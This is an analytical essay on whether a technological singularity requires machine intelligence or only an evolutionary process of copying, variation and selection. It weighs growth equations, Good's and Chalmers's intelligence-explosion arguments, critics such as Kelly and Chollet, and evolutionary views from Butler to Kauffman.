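# Does a Technological Singularity Need Machine Intelligence, or Only Evolution? The Roles of AI and Self-Replication

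## What singularity, evolution and intelligence mean in this question

A technological singularity is a period in which technological change accelerates so much that earlier trends and human foresight no longer help predict it. Most people who use the term expect machines smarter than people to cause it. Others think the essential requirement is an evolutionary process, in which things are copied with inherited variation and some variants leave more copies than others. Intelligence would then be one of several ways to drive that process. Still others emphasize growth in the number of workers, human or robotic, who produce more workers. These views differ in substance, but some of the disagreement arises because "singularity" and "intelligence" each have several meanings.

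### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, a mathematician who did early work on electronic computers. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and he gave no mechanism. He did not mention thinking machines in this remark, although the obituary also covers von Neumann's work on computing and his unfinished theory of automata.

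The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, popularised the word "singularity" and changed its meaning. He noted that von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential, and thought that without it the world would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Ulam's remark and Vinge's essay therefore define the word in ways that imply opposite answers to whether a singularity needs intelligence, before any evidence is considered.

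### Three meanings

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divided ideas about the singularity into three schools. One holds that change accelerates because technology helps produce more technology, so people who extrapolate from recent history underestimate future change. He names the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an advocate. Another school expects an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines repeatedly design more intelligent ones, as the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. The remaining school, Vinge's, holds that people can no longer foresee events once something smarter than them shapes those events, just as nobody can predict a chess program's next moves without playing at its level.

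These ideas support one another in their modest forms, but Yudkowsky points out that their strong forms contradict one another. If technology follows smooth curves, a forecaster can date inventions decades ahead, which should be impossible if superhuman minds make the future unpredictable. An intelligence explosion would also break the smooth curves, because progress would begin to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

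Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. His additions include a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis that grows out of rising complexity, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which he notes few people find plausible. He also lists the point where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. But the largest groups on his list are the same as Yudkowsky's.

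The three main meanings of singularity treat intelligence differently. Accelerating change does not refer to it. An intelligence explosion includes it by definition, so whether one could happen without intelligence is a question about language. A limit to prediction can involve greater intelligence but need not. Vinge argues that a lesser mind cannot forecast a greater one, but Sandberg's definition also allows rapid change alone to make forecasting impossible. Sandberg describes an economic model, due to Hamacher, in which prices and quantities keep adjusting to each other. For some supply and demand curves the sequence becomes chaotic, and small errors about the present grow until forecasts are worthless, even though nothing in the model is smarter than a market trader.

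Even specialists have moved between the definitions. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) described an event or phase that would radically change human civilisation, and listed robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology alongside AI as possible causes. Four years later, in *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) made superintelligence one of three defining features, along with acceleration and discontinuity. According to a footnote, Eden and colleagues had left superintelligence out of the earlier definition because they took it as implied. Supporters of the evolutionary view would deny that a singularity implies superintelligence.

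The term "intelligence explosion" has broadened. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops: one that needs only better AI software, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop in which AI also improves chip production, including the factories.

In 2026 the ambiguity appeared in business news. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in a letter that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though the letter also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that it had begun, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought humanity was only in its foothills. In July the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*,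 complained that none of the claimants he knew of had defined the word. He tried several definitions, including technology beyond human control, the merging of people with AI, and a future too opaque to predict, and judged that none fitted the present. In October Jack Clark (2026), a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, defined it in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* as AI systems speeding up science and technology until humans struggle to keep up. His definition makes AI part of the cause of the acceleration, whereas Ulam named no cause.

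The useful definition of a singularity for this question is one based on accelerating change and the loss of our ability to foresee what comes next, because it doesn't assume a cause.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Acceleration" also needs some care, and a single equation covers most of what matters:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here x is the size of whatever is growing (knowledge, output, a stock of robots), t is time in years, and k is the growth rate when x equals 1. The number e (not the base of natural logarithms) measures how strongly growth depends on size. Sandberg uses the same law with a single exponent in place of 1+e.

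If k is 0.02 (2 per cent) a year and x starts at 1, setting e = 0 gives exponential growth, in which x gains the same percentage every year and keeps doubling about every 35 years. Setting e = 1 gives hyperbolic growth. The percentage rises in proportion to x, and the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.02t). The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the third 6.25. At year 50 the denominator reaches zero and the formula diverges.

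| e | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 8 | x = 16 | Formula diverges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | year 41 | year 100 | year 183 | year 300 | never |
| 0 | year 35 | year 69 | year 104 | year 139 | never |
| 0.1 | year 33 | year 65 | year 94 | year 121 | year 500 |
| 1 | year 25 | year 37.5 | year 43.75 | year 46.9 | year 50 |

For any e above zero, each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the last, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, 1/(e·k) years when x starts at 1. When e is small, the divergence is very distant, and for a century or more a careful observer could hardly tell e = 0.1 from e = 0.

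A well-known argument for a singularity corresponds to the e = 1 case. Hutter (2012) quotes it from Yudkowsky in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. Computing speed is assumed to double every two years while humans do the research. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling of their speed halves the calendar time needed for the next, so the intervals are two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, which add up to four years. In this argument, intelligence is the reason e should be above zero, but the equation would behave the same way if e were positive for any other reason. Rival theories of the singularity in effect give different explanations for a positive e.

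Researchers disagree about whether there is a singularity at all. Sandberg concludes that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Kurzweil, in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that Sandberg quotes, found it hard to justify on theoretical grounds an exponent greater than 1 for the growth of knowledge. Growth can also fall between exponential and hyperbolic. Moravec worked out that if x grows at the rate x·(1 + log x), its doubling time keeps shrinking, but x never reaches infinity at a finite date. If the logarithm is squared, x does reach infinity at a finite date.

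No real quantity becomes infinite, because a limit that the equation leaves out slows growth first, such as a shortage of materials or energy, or a step that takes a minimum time. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so its material growth must eventually slow to a polynomial. The impossibility of infinite knowledge is not a good reason to reject every value of e above zero, as some economists have done. Sandberg seems right that a model can fit the present and the near future well and fail later, much as the infinities in theories of gravity mark the point where the theory stops applying. Fits of a hyperbola to human population, for example, worked until about 1970. The date of divergence is best read as the latest date by which a different regime must have taken over. Hutter thinks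 that physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict sense, but he adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that merely approaching them would leave a vastly different world.

The equation also helps interpret claims such as Stripe's. According to Kahn, new sign-ups to the company rose 50 per cent in a year, its biggest jump ever, and incorporations through one of its products more than doubled. One jump fits a higher k just as well as a positive e. With a higher k and e = 0, growth is faster, but forecasters can rely on the trend again once they have measured the new rate. Evidence for a singularity would have to show doubling times that keep getting shorter.

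### Evolution, copying and search

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, offspring resemble their parents in the features that vary, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Genes satisfy these conditions, but the conditions do not require genes, life or foresight. They can apply to any replicator, meaning anything that gets copied, such as a practice, a program or a machine, provided that its copies vary and the variations carry over.

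Replication alone does not improve what is copied. If a factory and all its replicas each build one exact replica a year, there will be about a thousand factories after ten years and about a million after twenty, but the newest will be no better than the original and the doubling time will still be one year. Replication can break with a trend once, when a fast doubling time replaces a slow one, and that might be dramatic for people living through it. But pure replication only produces more of the same. For the factories to improve, either their copies must vary while selection favours the better ones, or someone must redesign them.

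Redesign can draw on intelligence, which for this question can be defined narrowly as guided search. A search is guided to the extent that knowledge or prediction determines which variations to try, and blind to the extent that variations arise without any model of which are likely to work. Vinge wrote in 1993 that in natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator", so every trial uses up a life or a generation, whereas people can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He offered no measurement for that figure, but the speedup makes sense because rejecting a bad idea in the imagination uses almost no time or resources.

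Blind and intelligent search differ only in degree. A lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who knows nothing and never repeats a guess needs about 5,000 tries on average. If he knows that the first digit is a 1, he needs about 500. If he guesses correctly that the owner used a birth year beginning with 19, he needs about 50. No single step turns the search from blind to intelligent. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make intelligence a matter of degree by defining it as optimisation power divided by the resources used. On that measure even natural selection scores above zero, though it uses enormous resources for each result.

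Now suppose the lock clicks whenever a dial is in the right position. The ignorant thief can settle one dial at a time and needs at most 40 tries. Selection adds the same advantage to blind variation by keeping partial successes and starting the next round from them, so a process with no knowledge of the goal can still get far beyond what pure guessing would reach. How far depends on whether partial solutions to real problems are already worth something. Evolution and intelligence can also work together. A plant breeder leaves mutation to chance but picks the parents with a goal in mind, and an engineer with a sound theory still builds prototypes and discards most of them.

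### Three questions in one

"Does a singularity need intelligence?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether a singularity is conceivable without intelligence depends on how we define "singularity", so the answer tells us little about the world. If the word means accelerating change, then a singularity without intelligence is conceivable. The growth equation requires only a mechanism that keeps e above zero, and neither x nor whatever drives its growth has to think. If the word means an intelligence explosion, then a singularity requires intelligence by definition.

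Ulam's remark leaves room for a singularity without machine intelligence, in which humans supply the thinking. So does Vinge, whose four routes to superhuman intellect include improving the human brain biologically and connecting people closely to computers. He even thought that amplifying human intelligence might be much easier than creating machine intelligence. Hutter disagrees. He expects physical and biological limits to rule out a singularity through drugs or genetic engineering, and he expects the artificial part of a brain joined to a computer to outgrow the biological part until the biological part is superfluous. A singularity brought about by human scientists would not show that evolution is enough without intelligence, because much of the progress would still come from guided search by humans.

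Whether a singularity is likely in practice without AI depends on rates and bottlenecks, not on whether one is conceivable. Clark told the IMF that for half a century research productivity has fallen in most countries while the number of researchers has grown rapidly, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. In the equation, this would mean that human effort alone is barely enough to keep e from going negative. Clark believes that AI is now changing this, and mentions that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He is not a disinterested source, and code is an input to progress, so a tenfold rise in it could come with a much smaller rise in discoveries. But the slowdown he describes is a reason to doubt that human researchers would produce a singularity on their own.

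## The view that intelligence is what matters

Most people who expect AI to cause a singularity reason that technology comes from thinking, so a mind that thinks better should produce better technology, including better minds. Falling research productivity need not undermine their argument, because the decline has happened while researchers' brains have stayed the same.

### Good's argument

The idea predates the paper that made it famous. Muehlhauser (2012) lists two forerunners in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1959, before he named it.

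The most widely cited version of this view is from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

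This argument has a gap, because a machine might outdo every human engineer and still be unable to improve on itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills the gap by pointing out that if people designed the first such machine, it can be no better than the best machine people can design. If it is better at design than they are, it can design something better than their best, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and so on.

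In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but his guess that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry still looks plausible.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turns Good's paragraph into an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI, by which he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
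2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise to come true and decades for each of the others. All three hold only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a ban, or machines with no motivation to build successors. He thinks a lack of motivation is the defeater most likely to stop the process.

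One of his two arguments for the first premise comes from evolution (the other is that people will be able to simulate a brain). Evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, so people, who have forethought, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The case for intelligence therefore relies partly on what an unintelligent process achieved. The argument is weaker if evolution needed enormous luck to produce intelligence. People can only find themselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, so its success here is little evidence of how likely it was.

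The second premise depends on the method used to create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron isn't clearly extendible either, because a more exact simulation is only more like the original brain. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution usually are extendible. The premise therefore requires that AI come from one of these methods, or from something that soon leads to one. This has become easier to accept since 2010, because developers now build the leading AI systems by machine learning and have repeatedly improved them by changing the algorithms and extending the training.

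The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Both sequences satisfy Good's reasoning, since every machine designs a better one.

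Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument, though he expects the thesis to hold. He says that small differences in ability among people lead to large differences in what they design, and he compares Turing with an average person. The comparison is weak evidence, because Turing also had an unusual education and unusual colleagues, and he differed from an average person by much more than 10 per cent in whatever lets people design computers.

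The argument works even without the concept of intelligence, which some researchers doubt is a single thing. Chalmers replaces it with a capacity G. People must be able to build systems with more G than they have, and more G must bring a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with still more. His example of G is programming skill. If G also correlates with some capacity people care about, such as the ability to do science, then both will explode.

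So the essential requirement is self-amplification. Chalmers restricts G to cognitive capacities, but he grants in a footnote that evolution might count as an indirect case, in which less intelligent systems produce more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and selection. He sets it aside because he wants "creation" to mean something more direct. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, he went further and named simulated evolution as the most plausible way to start the process, from an intelligence that need not be very smart. Someone who thinks evolution is the essential process could agree with most of this.

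Even if all three premises are true, the result might not be a singularity in the sense of accelerating change. If machines improve by 10 per cent per generation and each generation takes a year, their ability doubles about every seven years for as long as the process lasts. This is exponential growth, with e equal to zero in the growth equation. Doubling times shrink only if the generations get shorter or the percentage gains get larger. Chalmers makes the generations shorter by adding a "speed explosion", in which each generation also runs on faster hardware. He notes that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other.

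### A search that improves itself

Vinge expects acceleration because minds can test ideas internally, while natural selection has to test them in the world. He thinks machines that ran these mental tests much faster than people do would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals. But he doesn't think speed alone would be enough. He imagines running a dog's mind very fast and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He calls a human-like mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and thinks the world after a singularity will depend on minds that are also better. He also thinks a singularity could fail to happen if nobody manages to automate hardware design. Computers would then become very powerful and level off, and there would be a golden age with no further progress.

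Yudkowsky took the comparison with natural selection further in 2008. He treats evolution and intelligence as two kinds of optimisation, meaning a process that finds the rare arrangements that work in a very large space of possibilities. If somebody put the parts of a car together at random, for example, the result would almost never be able to carry a passenger.

He then distinguishes a process from the things it improves. Evolution produced the enormously complicated anatomy of cats through a simple procedure of mutation, recombination and reproduction. That procedure has hardly changed. The few innovations that did change it, such as cells, DNA and sex, had such large effects that biologists organise the history of life around them.

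Brains search for designs much faster than natural selection, which takes millions of years to produce a complex design from scratch. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. But brains haven't redesigned themselves either. Writing and science help people make better use of their brains, which still have the same basic structure as those of the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own program would not be limited to a fixed structure, so each improvement could speed up the search for the next one.

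Yudkowsky accepts that technology has so far accelerated with roughly constant minds, because each invention opens the way to others. This concession matters to whether a singularity needs smarter minds, but he claims that improving the minds as well would completely change the curve of technological progress.

How far intelligence alone could drive a singularity depends on how much an AI's thinking improves when it works on improving itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. As Fermi's team drew out a control rod in steps, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time. Once k passed 1, the count kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

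The neutron count climbed that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. The value of k was 1.0006, and if the prompt neutrons alone had produced that value, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For AI, Yudkowsky calls the result a fizzle if k is below 1. If k is slightly above 1, AI raises economic growth gradually, a scenario he calls combustion and attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. If k is well above 1 and the delays are short, the result is an explosion. Rewriting a program takes little time but building a chip factory takes years, so he expects an explosion only if an AI can gain a great deal from better code and rented computers before it needs new factories.

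AI can speed up AI research a great deal even if the process fizzles and there is no explosion. With a k of 0.5, each improvement that people make leads to further improvements that together equal the first, so the total doubles. With a k of 0.9, the total is ten times what people contributed, but progress still stops when they stop contributing.

The argument for a fizzle is that many problems need exponentially more work for each further step. If w units of work return only log(w), then a million units return 13.8 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the next return by only about 0.00001, so the loop practically stops after one round.

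Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that intelligence does not become exponentially harder to improve. By the dates he uses, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each step in intelligence were exponentially harder than the one before, the second interval should have been far longer. He also argues from the energy used by the human brain, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If better brain circuitry had met sharply diminishing returns, evolution would have kept the same abilities in a smaller brain that used less energy. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that the benefits of additional thinking continued to outweigh the energy it required.

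This is decent evidence that intelligence met no barrier on the way to the human level, but much weaker evidence about what lies beyond it. Nobody has a scale for comparing the two steps, as Yudkowsky partly admits when he calls the improvement hard to quantify. He also thinks selection on brains very likely increased over time, so the later step may have taken less time but not less selection. And he grants that evolving a mind and engineering one almost certainly differ in difficulty.

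### Brains or culture

Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's reading of history in a 2008 debate, which they later published with colleagues. He argued that humans pulled ahead of other apes once they could copy and build on one another's discoveries, without any individual brain having to be remarkable. He expects AI to progress similarly, with many projects trading many small improvements and no single machine racing ahead.

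The AI researcher Quintin Pope gave this a more specific mechanism in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). An animal learns a great deal during its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when it dies, because evolution passes on only genes, which change very slowly. Once people could teach one another well enough, learning began to accumulate across generations, and human abilities rose quickly without a matching change in the brain. Pope thinks AI has no similar jump ahead, because training stores what a model learns in the model itself and doesn't discard it each generation. If so, the human jump is no reason to expect one in AI.

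Yudkowsky agrees about the waste, and makes the same point about cats, but he disagrees with the conclusion. Brains made culture possible. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees wired together to transfer skills directly would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

A defender of culture can answer that language may be a threshold that a species crosses only once. Most of the gain would come from crossing it, and cleverer machines couldn't cross it again. Yudkowsky doubts that people are far past the threshold, because they can talk but can't copy a complete skill from one head to another, or make a thousand duplicates of Einstein who share their thoughts. He also asks why the printing press seems to have done more for civilisation than writing or speech if the big gain from communication had already happened. This is a good objection, but part of the answer may be that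 printing arrived when there were more people with more to say.

The comparison with chimpanzees can't settle this, because humans differ from them in brains, language and numbers all at once. A comparison among humans is more useful, because technology has changed enormously since the invention of farming while the brain's design has barely changed. (Yudkowsky mentions one estimate that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold in that period, but suspects that much of it concerned things like digesting milk and wheat.) So accumulation can speed up technology without better brains, provided that the brains are already good enough to accumulate things, which the comparison with chimpanzees suggests is a demanding requirement.

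AI is also no less important if humans owe their power to culture. Yudkowsky describes a chess game in 1999 in which Garry Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet. The team played far better than any of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The team's members could only talk to one another, whereas AI systems could have copied the best player's skill to everyone. Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which Yudkowsky concedes weakens the example considerably. Still, if humans became powerful by sharing knowledge, machines that can share it exactly and instantly have an advantage even if none of them is smarter than a person.

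### Whether thinking is enough

In his 2008 essay "Thinkism", the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses that word for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no mind could work out how the human body ages just by reading everything scientists have published. Somebody has to do experiments on living cells, and those experiments can't go faster than the biological processes they study.

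Yudkowsky accepts part of this. Particle physicists wait years for accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still be waiting for telescope time. Mathematicians are limited only by how fast they think. He thinks most sciences are closer to mathematics, because most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the bottleneck, someone would keep it running, as they do with telescopes. This argument is ingenious but not very convincing, because an experiment can continue after the laboratory closes, as when cultures grow overnight in a biology laboratory.

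Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with a month of thinking followed by a month of experiment, so that it takes twenty months. If the researchers think a thousand times faster, the project still takes about ten months, so it runs only about twice as fast. If they also think better, and can learn as much from two well-chosen experiments as from the original ten, it takes about two months. Kelly's objection is therefore strongest against Vinge's weakly superhuman minds, which only think faster. Against minds that also think better, its strength depends on how much existing information people have not yet understood and how many experiments are unavoidable.

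Yudkowsky's favourite example has since been partly tested. In 2013 he argued that an AI that could predict the shapes of proteins by thought alone could order custom proteins from laboratories, and that molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, but six years later there is no molecular nanotechnology of the kind he described. The test isn't quite fair to him, since AlphaFold is a specialised program and he was imagining a superintelligence that would know how to use the predictions. DeepMind also trained AlphaFold 2 on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. Its success came from applying intelligence to a very large stock of finished experiments, which gives some support to both Kelly and Yudkowsky.

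In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to the idea of a single mind improving itself. He argues that an individual human brain can do rather little, and that most problem solving happens through civilisation's books, tools and institutions. No human has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own, so he sees no reason to expect an AI somewhat smarter than a human to do so. He adds that science already improves its own tools, and that its progress has stayed roughly steady even though the resources going into it have grown exponentially.

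Yudkowsky makes almost the same observation but explains it differently. He sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite vastly more scientists. He accepts that if problems get harder, or if each discovery has to wait for the one before, adding AI researchers will disappoint in the same way as adding human ones. But he puts more weight on human failings. Scientists spend many years in school, sleep, explain things to one another slowly and lose good ideas in bureaucracies. Machines might avoid all of these. He says the sociology of science is not his field, and I. J. Good's argument is no help in choosing between the explanations.

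Chollet's point about civilisation is strongest against an AI that works by itself. An AI inside a company can use the company's tools and data, work with its staff, and read nearly everything civilisation has written down. It can speed up civilisation without replacing it. But then the self-improving system is made up of people, machines and institutions, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Good's.

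*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, raises several further doubts. Walsh argues that a dog that thought faster would still not play chess, and Vinge would agree. He also argues that human intelligence isn't special in a way that should make it the tipping point. That's true, but the tipping point could as easily be lower as higher, and Chalmers allows that a system well below the human level could start the process if it were good at improving itself. Finally, Walsh notes that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it. A chess program can beat everyone in the world and still be unable to help design chess programs. This is a weakness in loose statements of the argument, and it is why Chalmers's G has to be an ability to build systems with more G.

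Walsh's remaining doubts are about diminishing returns and limits on what any computation can do. Like Chollet's point about steady scientific progress, they are about how large k is, which nobody can calculate from first principles.

### The loop in 2026

By 2026 AI companies had begun to measure how much AI contributes to its own improvement. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings.

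The company has not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This is consistent with a large rise in the AI share of the work, which can come with only a modest rise in speed, especially while experiments still have to wait for chips. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would run only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to take over at least half of the work to double the speed this way. This calculation is crude, because it treats research as a fixed list of tasks, and AI may also do things that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

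These figures don't closely match what Yudkowsky expected in 2013. He thought that a self-improving mind would either get stuck without outside help or improve explosively, with only a narrow range in between. Claude's share of the work rose over six months with plenty of outside help. The effect so far looks more like the gradual combustion that he attributed to Hanson, in which AI does a growing part of the thinking and growth speeds up as it does. Yudkowsky could reply that the system is still crossing the narrow range, and six months of data from one company can't rule that out.

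A doubling of speed also wouldn't by itself show that k is above 1, since the neutron count in Fermi's reactor rose before it levelled off. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to produce further improvements at least as large, without a matching increase in what people put in. AI companies keep adding staff and chips while their models improve, so we can't tell from their overall rate of progress how much comes from the loop and how much from the extra spending.

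## The view that an evolutionary process is enough

The rival view is that technology accelerates through an evolutionary process in which the results of each round make the next round faster. Intelligence can help, but on this view it doesn't cause the acceleration.

### Butler's letter

The idea appeared less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863, The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever and was advancing with "gigantic strides" while animals and plants advanced slowly. He wrote that watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

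In Butler's account, machines don't need minds to evolve. He wrote that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. Each owner only wants a better machine, but Butler expected these choices to add up to machines that regulate themselves and eventually rule the world, without anyone having to want that result. The process would end by producing something like intellect.

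The process still depends on human minds, though. Butler admitted that machines rely on people "for even the continuance of their species", because they have no reproductive organs and he could hardly imagine how they might get them. People do the copying, think of the variations and choose which ones to keep, so a steam engine evolves in much the same sense as a greyhound. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, notes that Butler later wrote about humans and machines evolving together, with machines changing the environment in which people develop. That is probably a better description, but it makes the human contribution even harder to separate out.

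### From genes to machines

In *River Out of Eden* (1995), the biologist Richard Dawkins compared the origin of life to an exploding star. A molecule that copies itself can set off what he called a "replication bomb" on a planet. He listed ten thresholds such an explosion might cross. Copying molecules come first, followed by bodies, teams of genes and many-celled organisms. Nervous systems come fifth, language seventh, and radio and space travel last. Minds therefore appear about halfway along, as one effect of an explosion that began without them. Dawkins also suggested that human culture might have set off a new replication bomb, in which people copy ideas, tunes and techniques from one another, items he had named memes in 1976.

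Replication can lead to an explosion, but replication alone does not guarantee a fast one. On Earth, roughly four billion years passed between the first copying molecules and the first radio.

In *The Meme Machine* (1999), the psychologist Susan Blackmore argued that copying helped to create human intelligence. Once our ancestors began to imitate one another, good imitators had an advantage, and brains grew larger as a result. About ten years later she proposed that digital information was emerging as a third replicator, after genes and memes, and called its units "temes". To pass her test, machines must do the copying, varying and selecting. An office photocopier fails because a person decides what to copy. A system that passed would no longer need the human contribution that Butler's machines depended on. Blackmore thought that computers and the internet were close to passing, although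 people still built all the hardware.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, focuses more on why the process should keep getting faster. He divides history into epochs and argues that evolution uses the results of each epoch to create the next. Chemistry produced DNA, evolution guided by DNA produced brains, and brains produced technology. By his figures, the most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while people were doubling the capacity of computers roughly every year.

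Kurzweil concludes that exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process. That is too strong, because horseshoe crabs reproduce with variation and selection like all other living things, yet they have looked much the same for hundreds of millions of years. He also doesn't think evolution would be enough without intelligence from here on. He describes the singularity as a merger of human minds with machines, and he expects progress after it to come from scientists far more intelligent than today's.

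*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) gives a recent version of the same idea, in which a singularity would continue a trend in both biology and technology. In this trend, systems reuse working parts to build more capable systems.

### The argument they share

These writers differ in many ways, but most of what they say fits one argument:

1. Copying, variation and selection can produce new ways to store, vary and select information, such as DNA, sex, brains, writing and computers.
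2. Each new way works faster than the one before it.
3. So change accelerates, and nobody has to design the acceleration.

In this view, DNA and sex drive the whole process. Yudkowsky also mentioned them, but as rare exceptions to the rule that evolution does not change its own procedure.

The conclusion depends on an assumption about how hard each new way is to find. Suppose evolution needs a million rounds of trial and error to find the next way, a round at first takes a year, and each new way is ten times as fast as the last. The stages then last a million years, 100,000 years, 10,000 years and so on, which all together come to less than 1.12 million years. But if each new way also takes ten times as many rounds to find as the last, every stage lasts a million years. Change still speeds up tenfold per stage, but its doubling time never shrinks. If each takes a hundred times as many rounds,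 the stages get longer and growth falls below exponential.

Diminishing returns are a problem for Good's intelligence explosion, and replacing intelligence with evolution does not remove the problem. The evolutionary view still needs a reason to think that progress makes further progress easier.

### How combinations multiply

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues give the best-developed reason for this view. They start from the "adjacent possible", meaning all the things one step away from what already exists. Gliders and internal combustion engines made the aeroplane possible, for example, and no one could have built a space shuttle before there were rockets. Every new thing can be used to make others, so the adjacent possible grows as people or organisms explore it.

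The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of things. Ten things make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Twenty things make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The equation that expresses this has the name TAP, for the theory of the adjacent possible. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, write it as:

M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i), summed from i = 1 to i = M(t)

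M(t) is the number of different things at time t, and C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The coefficient αᵢ is the fraction of those choices that produce something new in one time step. It falls as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to make work. The term for i = 1 covers changes to a single thing, such as improving an axe.

A simple choice is αᵢ = aⁱ, where a is a small number, so that each extra ingredient reduces the chance of success by the same factor. By the binomial theorem the sum is then (1+a)^M − 1, and if time runs continuously the equation becomes:

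dM/dt = (1+a)^M − 1

Starting from M₀, the number of things diverges after −ln(1 − (1+a)^(−M₀)) / ln(1+a) units of time. With a = 0.01 and M₀ = 10, that is about 237 units. The unit could be a year or a thousand years, depending on how often people try new combinations.

| Number of things | Time reached | Time until the number doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 65 |
| 20 | 65 | 60 |
| 40 | 125 | 52 |
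| 80 | 177 | 37 |
| 160 | 214 | 19 |
| 320 | 233 | 4 |
| 640 | 236.7 | 0.2 |

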